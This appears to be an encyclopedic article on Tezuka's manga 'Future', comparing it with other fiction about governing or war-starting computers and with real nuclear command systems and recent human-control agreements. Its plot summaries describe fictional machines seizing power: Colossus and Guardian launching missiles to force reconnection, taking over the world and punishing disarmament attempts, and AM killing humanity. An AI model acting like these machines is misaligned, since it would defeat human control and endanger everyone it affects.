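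Godart takes the worship as a sign of Tezuka's critical view of organised religion. The creatures who look up to a lonely ex-policeman as God also recall the citizens of Yamato, who believed that a machine could not be wrong. Kamijo, in *【本と名言365】手塚治虫*, quotes a remark by Tezuka that fits both cases. Tezuka said that however powerful science becomes, people are quite wrong to think they can become like gods, because they remain foolish living creatures.

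### What the phoenix shows him

After the others die, the phoenix shows Masato what the universe is made of. Godart treats this as the key to the whole story.

The demonstration begins with the smallest particle of matter, which is built like a solar system with a living being at its centre. The being's body is made of cells, which are themselves made of particles. Then the phoenix takes Masato far enough outward to see that the entire universe is a single particle. Many universes make up something like a cell, and these cells make up another living being. Tezuka calls this living universe the "cosmozone", which he writes with the Japanese characters for "universe" and "life".

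Godart concludes from it that matter has life at its core, so life is not a late by-product of dead matter. He also concludes that the universe resembles an organism more than a machine. Life evolves in circles, starting again after each destruction, and individuals come out of the larger life and return to it when they die. Saruta had to fail because he was trying to assemble life from lifeless parts, which don't exist in Tezuka's universe.

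Godart traces the idea that the smallest particle contains the whole to the Kegon sutra, a Buddhist scripture. He finds a closer match in Inoue Enryō (1858–1919), a Buddhist philosopher who accepted evolution but rejected the view that the world is only matter. In an 1899 book on the indestructibility of the soul, Enryō described the universe as a living thing from which souls emerge and to which they return, as if going home. Masato's story ends similarly, when the phoenix tells him that he has become part of the cosmozone and invites him into its body, where he finds Tamami and merges with her.

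The phoenix also tells Masato that the human race is a disease the universe is suffering from. The phoenix says human evolution "has taken a mistaken course", so humanity has to die out and evolve again.

### The slugs

The first intelligent animals to inherit the Earth are slugs. According to TV Tropes, Masato is not pleased, and he feels little sympathy for the last slug as it struggles to survive. The contributor doesn't blame him, because the slugs wiped themselves out in a world war.

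Flickside doesn't mention slugs, but it confirms the general pattern, with Masato watching the world decay, revive and die again, over and over. Neither account has computers ruling the slugs or starting their war. A fan wiki is weak evidence for what a story leaves out, but its contributor would probably have mentioned slugs with computers of their own, so the slugs most likely fought the war themselves.

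If so, a species in "Future" can destroy itself even if it isn't human and hasn't handed its decisions to machines. Both points matter in deciding what Tezuka blames for the end of the world.

### Blaming the computers

The computers are the obvious culprits, since they start the war. Martí Escayol (2011), in *El discurso ambiental en Osamu Tezuka*, a study of Tezuka's environmental themes, writes that the city computers fight each other illogically. She thinks the plot grew out of a fear that computers would behave strangely. If the computers are to blame, humanity dies out because it let them govern, and keeping machines out of government would be enough to prevent this.

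This explains the last war reasonably well, since human rulers might have compromised. But the computers' deadlock follows logically from their belief that they cannot be wrong, so "illogical" is not quite the right word for what they do.

But blaming the computers leaves too much of the book unexplained. People had already ruined the surface in earlier wars, and the slugs later destroyed themselves, apparently without any computers involved. Before the final war, the phoenix told Saruta that the disease was human civilisation, not the machines that governed it.

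Another reason for doubt is that Martí Escayol herself discusses "Future" among Tezuka's stories about the nuclear arms race, which she reads as a kind of illustrated chronicle of the Cold War. In 1967, people ran the governments that threatened each other with nuclear weapons. If Hallelujah and Danyuba stand in for Washington and Moscow, the story can hardly mean that human government would have been safe.

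The story also includes a sympathetic machine, the robot Robita. Tezuka gave Robita its partly human origin only later, so that origin cannot settle what he meant in 1967. Still, a writer hostile to machines would be unlikely to return to one and write a tragedy about it.

### Blaming the people who stopped judging

Badman puts the responsibility on people when he writes that man is dehumanised by the computers "he lets control" the cities.

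Badman makes the remark while comparing "Future" with "Resurrection", in which Leon keeps some of his humanity even as a mass-produced robot. Badman reads the Robitas' collective suicide as a sign of self-determination, however terrible. The citizens of Yamato still have human bodies and brains, but they have stopped deciding things for themselves. By this standard the robot is more human than they are, so people dehumanise themselves by giving up their own judgment, not by living with machines or even turning into one.

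Delegation therefore does harm even if no war ever comes. If Hallelujah had governed wisely for a thousand years and never quarrelled with anyone, its citizens would have been safe and probably comfortable, but they would still have lost the ability to tell a good order from a bad one. Masato shows this loss long before the first bomb goes off, when he seriously considers obeying the order to kill Tamami.

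The worship of Masato fits this view too. Nobody programmed the new species to look up to him, and he does not give them laws or ask for obedience, but they seem to want somebody above them. If intelligent creatures look for an authority that cannot be wrong, a computer is only one of the things they might choose.

People who think for themselves do not save the world in "Future" either. Rock always makes his own plans, and he is the most dangerous man in Yamato. Human beings fought the earlier wars before they handed power to the computers, so they presumably chose those wars themselves. At the end of the book, a man with no computer near him is trying to kill the phoenix. Independent judgment may be necessary to avoid disaster, but Tezuka gives no reason to think it is enough.

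### Blaming civilisation

The phoenix's own explanation accounts for more of the plot. Godart reports that in the closing pages the phoenix laments that humanity evolves wrongly every time, and that people always develop their civilisation until they strangle themselves. By this account, the computers are only what humanity happened to be using when it did this in 3404.

Godart points out that the biologist Oka Asajirō (1866–1944) taught almost exactly this. Oka became the best-selling biologist in pre-war Japan with his *Lectures on Evolutionary Theory* of 1904. He relied less on natural selection than on orthogenesis, a since-abandoned theory that species keep developing in a fixed direction. According to Oka, every dominant species owes its success to some special feature, which keeps developing after it stops being useful and eventually kills off the species. In humans, the fatal features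 were intelligence and hands left free by walking upright. Together they produced technology and civilisation, which gave people power over nature and would one day ruin them. Oka also warned that nature might take revenge. He was writing against the official optimism of a rapidly modernising Japan.

Tezuka had already used the idea in *Metropolis* (1949), some eighteen years before he invented Hallelujah for "Future". The story, about an artificial human being, opens with a Dr. Bell explaining that the mammoth "became too advanced" and died out as a result. Bell wonders whether humans might also advance too far and wipe themselves out with their science. The governing computers in "Future" are a later illustration of this theory of self-destruction.

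The resemblance does not prove that Tezuka got the theory from Oka. Godart thinks Tezuka had probably heard of such a popular author, and as a bullied schoolboy Tezuka took refuge in books about biology. But Godart has no document that connects the two. He says he knows of no evidence that Tezuka read Enryō either, and explains that likeness by saying such ideas had become widespread in Japan. The same explanation would work for Oka. Tezuka could have picked up the theory from a teacher or a magazine without learning whose it was.

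The theory is weak as biology, because natural selection gives no species a fixed course to follow and mammoths did not die of being too advanced. But it works very well as an account of "Future", where it explains both the wars before the computers took over and the war that the computers start. It also explains the slugs if the blame is moved from hands to intelligence, since the slugs have no hands but are intelligent and evidently have weapons.

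The slugs make the same mistake as people, which is harder to reconcile with the view that the fault lies in *human* nature. EBSCO describes the whole series as being about "the karma of humanity", an endless cycle in which people repeat the mistakes that make them suffer. That description fits the historical stories better than it fits the slugs. Tezuka seems to distrust any creature clever enough to build a civilisation. Tanaka, in *War and Peace in the Art of Tezuka Osamu*, likewise finds deep scepticism towards science and civilisation in all of Tezuka's work, along with respect for every living thing.

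Creamer (2024), writing about the *Phoenix* series, gives a more specific cause, saying that "shortsightedness and distrust of the Other" destroyed life on Earth. This explanation can apply to the slugs too, since any animals that live in groups can learn to fear other groups. It also connects otherwise unrelated parts of the plot. The authorities hunt the moopies, who are literally aliens, and Rock thinks of Tamami as an animal. Hallelujah and Danyuba each conclude that a computer that disagrees must be defective, which is a clear case of distrusting outsiders. Creamer's explanation fits the ruined surface and Saruta's tubes less well, because the problem there is what civilisation does to nature rather than what one group does to another.

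Even if civilisation is to blame, and the computers only decided when humanity would destroy itself, delegating the decision to them still matters. It takes away the chance of second thoughts, the one thing that might have broken the cycle. The phoenix hopes that people will one day realise their mistake, and human rulers who are about to start a war may at least reconsider. In Yamato, people have handed the decision to a machine that cannot reconsider, and they have lost the habit of questioning its decisions themselves.

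### Is the phoenix right?

The case against civilisation depends heavily on the phoenix, and a sceptical reader might ask why anyone should believe it. "Future" is full of warnings about authorities that nobody questions, yet the phoenix announces the true nature of the universe and declares that the whole human race has to die out, which goes further than Hallelujah's wish to get rid of the moopies.

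The phoenix isn't a reliable moral guide elsewhere in the series either. TV Tropes describes it as a kindly goddess in some stories and a cruel punisher in others. It also seems to share responsibility for the disaster. The diagnosis that Godart quotes begins with "having let the human race be born and evolve", which implies that someone allowed this to happen, apparently many times.

Still, unlike the computers, the phoenix does not govern. It tells people what it thinks is wrong with them and then leaves them to get on with their lives, even when it expects them to fail. Tezuka evidently meant readers to take it seriously. Godart describes a speech Tezuka gave to 1,400 students at his old school in October 1988, a few months before his death, in which he said that the phoenix stood for life itself and that "everything is alive". What happens to the slugs in the plot also supports the phoenix's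 diagnosis, whether or not anyone trusts the bird.

### How much hope the ending offers

The story closes with the phoenix hoping that perhaps this time human beings will see their mistake and use life correctly. Interpretations of the cycle differ in how comforting they make this ending. Flickside compares the cycle to Nietzsche's eternal recurrence, the idea that everything repeats forever, and finds something "oddly comforting" in a view broad enough to include everything life has to offer. Creamer, in *Phoenix*, calls the hope distant because Tezuka keeps showing that a few good or enlightened people cannot change humanity's course. TV Tropes says most bluntly that the phoenix keeps trying but never succeeds.

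A little arithmetic, which is not in the manga, shows how these reactions can all be reasonable. Suppose that each new humanity has a 1% chance of choosing better, whatever happened to the ones before. The chance that at least one of the next 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over 300 attempts it is about 95%. The phoenix has unlimited time, so it has reason to hope, but the people alive in any one cycle still have a 99% chance of ending like Yamato.

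Trying again can help only if there is some chance of success. When the phoenix says that evolution took a mistaken course, it implies that another course was possible. If Oka was right, there was no other course, because the intelligence that makes a civilisation possible also destroys it, and no number of attempts will help.

The new humans in "Future" also can't learn from the old ones, because there are no survivors to pass anything on. Masato remembers everything, but he has disappeared into the phoenix by the time the story reaches the man who hunts it. Martí Escayol describes a more hopeful situation in Tezuka's *Apollo's Song* (1970). Humanity loses control of the Earth because of pollution, and a race of clones takes over and exploits nature just as badly, even cutting the top off Mount Fuji to use the space. But some humans survive and have learned from their mistakes, and Martí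 Escayol thinks the clones could learn as well.

Tezuka's first readers had finished "Dawn" in the same magazine only a month before "Future" began. If the end of "Future" does lead back to "Dawn", they already knew how the new humanity that the phoenix has such hopes for would behave. In "Dawn", as Garrity recounts, warlike neighbours wipe out almost all of a boy's tribe, and a queen sends him to hunt the firebird for its blood.

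## Earlier and later fiction about machines that rule or start wars

Governing computers and machines that start nuclear wars had already appeared in other fiction when "Future" began in December 1967. Two Japanese novelists had each written about one of these themes, and a British writer and an American writer had combined them. Tezuka added the idea of putting computers in charge of rival states and having them go to war with each other.

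### Wars that people start

In Tezuka's early war stories, humans are to blame for war, as they were for the one he lived through. The American raids on Osaka began on the night of 13 March 1945, when bombers dropped 70,000 incendiaries in three hours and killed 3,000 civilians. By the last raid, on 14 August, more than 10,000 people in the city had died, according to *War and Peace in the Art of Tezuka Osamu*. Tezuka remembered that the incendiaries sounded like heavy rain as they fell on his factory, and that rain black with soot followed. He did not draw the experience directly until 1974, in the autobiographical manga *The Paper Fortress*.

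Tezuka turned to nuclear war much sooner. *The Future World*, known in English as *Nextworld*, came out in two volumes in January and February 1951. Many of the story's more than twenty characters contribute to the disaster, according to the official Tezuka website's page *Next World*. President Whisky of the Uranium Union runs secret factories under the tundra with forced labour and brainwashes workers who protest. In the Star Nation, a tramp named Lamp becomes a billionaire overnight. When he hears that the Earth is doomed, he buys up the country's technology to build a rocket for himself and his family. A scientist warns an international conference about the effects of atomic tests, but nobody listens. Rock also appears, as a newspaper owner's son whom the Star Nation forces to spy. In "Future", he takes Lamp's role and plans to leave a ruined planet.

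Tezuka later wrote that he had planned a sad ending for *The Future World* but changed his mind because the fighting in Korea had stopped and Japan had signed the San Francisco peace treaty. This can't be right, since Japan signed the treaty in September 1951, seven months after the second volume appeared, and the Korean armistice came in 1953. Tezuka had a poor memory for dates. Akihiro Yamamoto, in a chapter of Jawinski and Richter's *Fissures. Nuclear Post-War Japan* (2024), notes that Tezuka attributed Astro Boy's Japanese name, Atom, to a hydrogen bomb test that took place six years after he chose it. But there is no reason to doubt that he planned a sad ending and gave it up, and he finally drew one in "Future".

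Tanaka reads *The Future World* as a story in which there is no absolute justice, because everything depends on its relation to everything else. The war between the two powers looks petty beside the conflict between humans and a superior new species, and that conflict looks petty once gas threatens the whole Earth. The computers in "Future" are at the opposite extreme, since each considers its own judgment absolutely right.

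In Tezuka's *The Age of the Deluge* (1955), a secret Japanese nuclear arsenal near the North Pole blows up by itself, and the flood puts a third of Japan under water. People are to blame for building the arsenal, but no enemy attacks and no leader gives an order.

Tezuka's best-known machine of those years, Astro Boy, makes peace between two peoples in his first story, which began in 1951. Refugees from an exploded planet reach Earth. They look exactly like humans except for their bigger ears, and the two peoples fight once food runs short. Astro Boy persuades half of each to leave together and look for another planet. Tanaka explains that Astro Boy can mediate because he belongs to neither side, since he is artificial and, unlike every human, has no double among the aliens. Hallelujah and Danyuba are not neutral in this way, because each governs one of the sides in their quarrel.

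In an Astro Boy story of 1952–53, a criminal takes control of a huge malfunctioning robot called Frankenstein, and Astro Boy eventually turns it into a good one. Yamamoto identifies the premise as the modern but naive view that technology is good or evil depending on how people use it. This usual explanation for a dangerous robot doesn't fit either computer in Phoenix: Future. No criminal takes control of Hallelujah. The people of Yamato want it to govern them, and they use it for that.

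Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", was an older model for stories in which machines destroy the human race. In the play, artificial workers wipe out their makers. Tezuka read Čapek, and Tanaka is certain that Čapek's scepticism about science heavily influenced Tezuka's early manga. Tanaka adds that Tezuka, unlike Čapek, never gave up hope that people were wise enough to use science well. "Future" fits that contrast awkwardly, because its hope depends on the next human race, after this one has failed.

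### Abe's forecasting machines

Kōbō Abe's novel *Inter Ice Age 4*, serialised in 1958 and 1959, depicted a computer involved in politics nearly ten years before Tezuka did. Several critics call it the first full-length Japanese science fiction novel.

In Abe Kōbō's novel *Inter Ice Age 4*, the Soviet Union builds a machine, Moscow 1, that accurately forecasts the weather and the economy. Its successor, Moscow 2, forecasts political events and predicts a communist future. Japan builds its own machine, KEIGI-1, under Dr Katsumi. According to 解's *The Memory and Manchuria in Abe Kōbō's novel Inter Ice Age 4*, the United States objects so strongly to political forecasting that Japan confines its machine to harmless subjects. Katsumi therefore decides to forecast the future of one ordinary man. Someone murders the man before Katsumi can do this, so he connects the corpse to the machine, which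 reconstructs the man's memories.

The American objection makes sense only if a forecast is a form of power. People who believe that communism will win may stop resisting it, which helps the forecast come true. 解 quotes another critic, Kazunori Nakano, who makes the point more exactly. He argues that a forecast has no force until somebody takes it up, and that whoever controls the technology can choose which results the public hears, so the forecast's power doesn't faithfully reflect what the machine predicted. Xu, in *Reflections on Modernity and Ethics of Science and Technology*, also finds collusion between technology and political power in the novel, and reads it as satire on Japan's predicament between the two superpowers.

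KEIGI-1 eventually forecasts that the sea will cover the land. A secret organisation responds by taking human embryos and altering them to breathe water. One of the embryos is Katsumi's child, whom his wife lost through a forced abortion. The machine predicts the future but does not rule anyone, and the people who believe its predictions do terrible things to prepare.

The machine's limits also differ from Hallelujah's. A researcher named Wada tells Katsumi that it can answer questions but can't think of any, so its usefulness depends on the person asking. Nagano traces this idea through the novel in *安部公房『第四間氷期』覚書* and finds that Katsumi's colleagues treat every forecast as depending on its starting assumptions. But the machine, speaking in a recording of Katsumi's own voice, tells him that it has no consciousness but something more certain, and that whatever he does, he will never step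 outside its program.

Katsumi also gets a reason from his machine, which the citizens of Yamato apparently never get from theirs. When his assistant asks the machine to check Katsumi's theory about the murder, a red lamp lights up to show a flaw. Asked what the flaw is, the machine explains that his first assumption is a leap, because he has ignored evidence of a trade in embryos. The machine is right, but Katsumi cannot bear to believe it, even though he invented it.

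Abe's novel treats resistance more uncomfortably than "Future" does. Tezuka rewards Masato, in a way, for refusing an order. Katsumi also refuses and tries to kill the water-breathing child, but he is killed by an assassin acting for the machine's forecast version of him. Abe leaves open whether Katsumi is defending humanity or only his own comfortable idea of it. Nagano thinks the novel makes readers doubt themselves too, because they have followed Katsumi's reasoning for half the book before they learn how bad that reasoning is.

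### Komatsu's war without people

In Sakyō Komatsu's *Fukkatsu no hi* ("The Day of Resurrection", 1964; published in English as *Virus*), a machine starts a nuclear war, as computers do in *Phoenix: Future*. A plane crash in the Alps releases a germ weapon called MM88, which kills almost everyone on Earth within months. About 10,000 people survive at research stations in Antarctica.

In Washington, a dying American general has left on the Automatic Reaction System, a command computer that will fire the country's missiles if it detects a Soviet attack. Yoshizumi, a Japanese seismologist in Antarctica, predicts an earthquake in Alaska strong enough to destroy a radar station, which the system would register as an attack. The Soviet Union has left a similar system, and some of its missiles may be aimed at an old American base in Antarctica. Yoshizumi and an American major go to Washington to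 switch off the computer under the White House, and two Russians set out for Moscow. The earthquake strikes as Yoshizumi and the major arrive, and they reach the bunker too late.

Both machines do what their designers wanted, on behalf of two countries whose people have been dead for years. Neither governs anyone, and they don't disagree with each other. The survivors know where the off switch is, but they live at the other end of the world.

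The missiles then save the human race, because most of the Soviet warheads are neutron bombs, whose radiation changes MM88 into a form harmless to people. The survivors can then leave Antarctica. Taillandier, in *Coping with Disaster through Technology*, notes that the system's initials are also those of acute radiation syndrome, and calls this a wry pun "whether intended or not". He places the novel among stories in which the danger comes from science and technology themselves. He also cites Takumi Shibano, who defined science fiction as being about products of human reason that separate from reason and continue without it. The definition fits Hallelujah at least as well as it fits Komatsu's missile computer.

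Komatsu is otherwise much more hopeful than Tezuka. Russians and Americans work together in Antarctica, and Taillandier quotes a critic who places Komatsu "firmly within the horizons of progress". His survivors can rebuild with everything they have learned, whereas Tezuka lets humanity begin again only after it has lost all its knowledge.

### Accidents, generals and the doomsday machine

American writers were meanwhile imagining how a nuclear war might start against the wishes of the people in charge. *Fail-Safe*, a novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, ran in the *Saturday Evening Post* in October 1962, partly during the Cuban missile crisis. In the novel, an equipment fault sends a real attack order to a group of American bombers. The President cannot call them back because the crews have trained to ignore any spoken order to turn back once they have passed a certain point, in case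 the Soviet Union imitates his voice.

The President can still telephone Moscow, however. He helps the Soviet side shoot at his own planes, and when one gets through, he has New York destroyed in exchange for Moscow to prove that the attack was a mistake. The bargain is horrible, but it ends the war after two cities are destroyed. Hallelujah and Danyuba could not make such an offer, because one side would first have to admit an error.

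In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the fault lies with an American general who has gone mad and sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. One of the bombers cannot receive the order to return. The Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will make the Earth's surface uninhabitable if anyone attacks, and nobody can switch it off. Its designers made it automatic because an enemy might hope that a person would be unwilling to use it.

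The reasoning is sound if the attacker suspects that the machine exists. If an attacker values a first strike at 60 and waiting at 50, and gives probability *q* to the existence of a doomsday machine that would reduce the value of striking to 0, then striking is worth 60(1 − *q*) on average. This falls below 50 once *q* exceeds one sixth, so even a suspicion could be enough to deter the attack. But the Soviet leaders in the film have kept their machine secret while they wait for a good occasion to announce it, so *q* is 0 and the machine has no deterrent effect.

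Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* has a President who understands the danger and tries to prevent the attack, while the people of Yamato have no such leader. He fails because earlier decisions, made for sensible reasons, have left him no way to stop it.

*Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove* have similar premises. Kubrick based *Dr. Strangelove* on *Red Alert* (1958), a thriller by the British writer Peter George, who sued over *Fail-Safe* because its premise was so close to his book's. The parties settled out of court.

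### Rival computers that join forces

The two Western stories closest to "Future" appeared shortly before it. In *Colossus* (1966), a novel by the former British naval officer D. F. Jones, the President of the United States of North America gives a computer, Colossus, the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. He is glad to be rid of the responsibility, but the computer's designer, Charles Forbin, is less sure. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks to be connected to it.

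The two machines begin with simple arithmetic and move on to mathematics that no human understands. When the leaders become alarmed and cut the connection, both computers launch missiles until the leaders restore it. The computers then act as one and take control of the world. Forbin's colleagues secretly try to disarm the warheads, but Colossus finds out.

Jones's computers, Colossus and Guardian, compare their reasoning, which Hallelujah and Danyuba never do. They reach agreement, partly because their builders gave them much the same task of preventing an attack. But agreement between the machines doesn't protect people either, because once the two computers join, neither government has a computer to counter the other's.

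Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" appeared in an American magazine in March 1967. In the story, China, Russia and the United States have each built a vast computer to fight a third world war that has become too complicated for people to manage. One of the machines becomes conscious, absorbs the others and kills everyone except five people, whom it tortures for more than a century. The machine, which calls itself AM, hates its makers because it can think but cannot live or move about.

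AM's motive is easier to grasp than Danyuba's. AM's victims can understand that they face an enemy, and the narrator finds one way to defy it, by killing his companions to free them. Tezuka's computers show no hatred of the people they destroy and may not be thinking of them at all.

The table sets these works beside "Future".

| Work | What people delegate | What sets off the disaster | Do rival machines join or fight? | Can people intervene? |
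|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Future World* (1951) | Nothing: leaders decide | A war between two powers, while poisonous gas closes in | No rival machines | Yes, but the leaders make peace too late |
| *Inter Ice Age 4* (1958–59) | Forecasting | Rising seas, and people who act in secret on a forecast | Neither: they are rivals only in forecasting | Katsumi tries, and dies |
| *Fail-Safe* (1962) | Transmission of the attack order | An equipment fault | No rival machines | Partly: the leaders limit the war to two cities |
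| *Fukkatsu no hi* (1964) | Retaliation | An earthquake that destroys a radar station | Fight, with nobody left to defend | Yes, at the bunker, but they come too late |
| *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) | Retaliation | A general's order to attack | Only one side has a machine | No, by design |
| *Colossus* (1966) | Launch authority | Contact between two defence computers | Join | They try, and the computer punishes them |
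| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | The running of a world war | A war computer that becomes conscious | Join | Only by killing one another |
| "Future" (1967–68) | Government, including war | A quarrel between two governing computers | Fight | Nobody stops them |

"Future" is the only one of these stories in which people hand over the whole of government before the disaster. In the others, they give a machine one task, usually a military one, and keep their presidents and parliaments. This difference explains much of what is distinctive about Tezuka's version. Jones and Ellison have to begin with weapons, while Tezuka can first show computers ruling in peacetime, through the ban on moopies and the order to kill Tamami. The war then grows out of a habit of obedience that readers have already seen.

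"Future" is less original as a story about machines starting a war. Three years earlier, in *Fukkatsu no hi*, Komatsu had written about a nuclear exchange between two automatic systems and paid much closer attention to how one might happen. That novel and *Dr. Strangelove* also explain more about why a government would install such a system.

### Computer rule in later manga

Governing computers became common in Japanese comics during the 1970s. The best-known example after Tezuka's is Keiko Takemiya's *Toward the Terra*, a manga that ran from 1977 to 1980. In it, people have ruined the Earth, decided that they can't be trusted to govern themselves, and handed control to a network of computers. The computers assign children to foster parents, then test them at fourteen and erase most of their childhood memories. The test is used to find the Mu, a new human type with psychic powers, whom the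 authorities kill.

Takemiya's premise has much in common with Tezuka's, including a persecuted minority with unusual mental gifts, like his moopies. But her computers form a single system, and her war is between the society they govern and the people they have excluded, who escape, build a fleet and return. Without internal conflict, the system can last for centuries, so the characters have to decide whether to overthrow it, a decision the characters in "Future" never reach.

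In Katsuhiro Otomo's *Fireball*, an unfinished fifty-page story from January 1979, a computer called ATOM secretly runs a city. The public believes that a ruthless woman director governs it. ATOM calls her "Mama". The director takes a policeman with weak psychic powers, cuts away much of his body and connects his brain to the computer. His younger brother belongs to a group that is fighting to expose the system. When guards shoot the brother, the policeman wakes and turns into a ball of fire.

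The name is a homage to Astro Boy, who is called Atom in Japan, so Tezuka certainly influenced *Fireball* in that respect, but this does not show that Otomo took the governing computer from "Future". Otomo had to rush the ending, and his frustration with it led him to his most famous work, *Akira*, which keeps the psychics and the rebels but has no computer in charge.

### Tezuka returns to the material

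Tezuka reworked parts of "Future" in *Phoenix 2772*, a 1980 animated film that he wrote with its director, Taku Sugiyama. Rock and Dr Saruta appear in it, along with Godo, a young man who refuses to kill harmless aliens and falls in love with someone his society forbids him to love. Computers raise the children and choose what each will become. Children of the ruling class are exempt, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the film.

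Because of the exemption, the machines in the film help one class of people to rule another, whereas in "Future" people serve machines. The government, rather than the machines, causes the film's disaster. The Earth is short of energy, so the government drills for heat beneath the crust, and the resulting earthquakes destroy the planet. The politician responsible believes he is doing the right thing, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction.

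The ending also reverses the manga's. The phoenix offers Godo what it gave Masato, a drink of its blood and a very long wait for the Earth to recover. He asks to die in exchange for an immediate recovery, and the phoenix agrees. So the film removes both the war between computers and Masato's loneliness, the two things that make "Future" so bleak. Tezuka may have wanted a gentler story for a cinema audience, and he may also have found an energy crisis more topical in 1980, a few months after the second oil shock.

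Japanese television adapted "Future" under its own name in 2004, as the last two of thirteen episodes directed by Ryōsuke Takahashi, matching its place in the story's chronology. The series showed "Resurrection" seven weeks earlier, so viewers could learn about Robita's human past, and meet at least one machine they might sympathize with, before they saw the cities of the year 3404.

### Who influenced whom

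Only some of the similarities among these works can be traced to influence. Čapek's influence on Tezuka is well documented, as are Kubrick's debt to *Red Alert* and Otomo's homage. No similar evidence connects "Future" with *Colossus* or Ellison's story, although all three appeared within about two years. There is also no evidence that Tezuka took his computers from Abe or his war from Komatsu, though he could easily have read both. Newspapers around the world reported on missiles and computers in the 1960s, so writers could have combined the two independently.

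No AI safety writer is known to have used "Future" as a source or to have been directly influenced by it. This may be partly because *Colossus* was written in English and became an American film in 1970, while Tezuka's story did not reach English-speaking bookshops until 2002.

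## Real nuclear command and AI war games compared with the story

No real state has put a computer in charge of both its government and its weapons, as Yamato and Lengood do. But several steps in the story have real counterparts. Computers have given false warnings of attack, and the Soviet Union built a system that could retaliate after its leaders were dead. More recently, researchers have had AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in war games and counted how often the models used nuclear weapons.

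### How a warning becomes a launch order

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and equipment that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold a nuclear strike. In the United States, satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust soon after take-off, and ground radars later track the missile. Officers at a warning centre in Colorado judge whether the signals look like a real attack. If they do, senior commanders call the President, who alone has launch authority, the power to order the use of nuclear weapons.

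The President can ask for advice but needs nobody's consent. To give the order, the President reads out a code as proof of identity, and the Pentagon sends a coded message to the crews. The crews check the message and carry out the order, and nobody can call a missile back after launch.

A missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast can take much less. A President who wants to fire American land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them has only part of that time. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide.

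Machines therefore do much of the detection, while people judge the warning, give the order and launch the missiles. In "Future", Hallelujah judges and decides, and any people involved in the attack only obey.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls this a risky decision and notes that people sometimes credit Petrov with saving the world.

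Petrov had good reasons to doubt the alarm: he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles, the satellite system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Thirty years later, Petrov recalled that at the time he had thought the odds of a real attack were about fifty-fifty.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a good warning system can leave an officer so unsure. Suppose the system never misses a real attack and gives a false alarm on one night in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on any given night is one in a million, false alarms are about a hundred times as common as attacks, so a warning has only about a 1% chance of being true. In a tense year, the chance of an attack might be as high as one in 10,000 a night. Attacks and false alarms would then be equally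 common, and a warning would have a 50% chance of being true, which was Petrov's own estimate.

The radars can show whether an attack is real if there is time. If they would detect 99% of real attacks and almost never give a false alarm, then detecting nothing by the time the missiles should have come into view would lower the chance of an attack from one half to about 1%. A few more minutes to decide can therefore help more than a better satellite.

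Petrov stopped a false report of an attack from reaching leaders who would have had very little time to check it. To say he "saved the world" may be too strong, because he did not have launch authority and the people above him might also have doubted the warning.

"Future" shows nobody in Yamato with a job like Petrov's. Petrov also knew that his machine was new and could be wrong, while the citizens of Yamato believe their machine is infallible. An officer who had grown up in Yamato would probably have believed the satellite warning.

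### Perimeter

The Soviet system Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, is the closest real arrangement to automatic retaliation, in which a nuclear strike follows a detected attack without a fresh human decision. It went on duty in 1985 and was meant to ensure that Soviet missiles would still be fired if an American strike killed everyone with the authority to order a launch. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on it and later described it to American researchers.

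In these accounts, Perimeter stayed inactive until the leadership switched it on in a crisis. It then used light, radiation and seismic sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it found explosions and got no answer, launch authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire special rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a version without any people but rejected it.

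Perimeter still left the launch decision to humans, but they were relatively junior officers who would already have had permission to launch, believed their leaders were dead and had no one to ask for advice. It is hard to say how free they would have felt to refuse. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system was still in service, but Russia has not published how it works now.

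Perimeter is closer to the missile computers in Komatsu's *Fukkatsu no hi* than to Danyuba. It was built to answer an attack and could not start a war over a disagreement. Yarynich thought it made war less likely, since a leader who can count on retaliating later has less reason to act on a doubtful warning. That argument works well for a leader facing an alarm like Petrov's. As a deterrent, though, Perimeter had the same flaw as the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, because the Soviet Union kept it secret.

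### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recommended widening the agreement to all nuclear-armed states. If that proved too difficult, leaders could each make the same promise on their own.

The United Nations General Assembly followed in late 2025 with its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, though its resolutions do not bind governments. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons has no reason to flatter nuclear-armed states, but its *AI and the absurdity of nuclear deterrence* (2026) reports strong international agreement on human control of launch decisions and finds no government or strategist currently calling for AI to take them over.

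Donald Trump and Xi made a broader agreement when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements. Faisal (2026) quotes Bessent in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* as saying that "SI", the administration's term for advanced AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

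The 2024 agreement covered a single decision, whereas this one covers every major military action but is vaguer. Bessent said that humans should always be "involved", which could mean making the decision or merely approving it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

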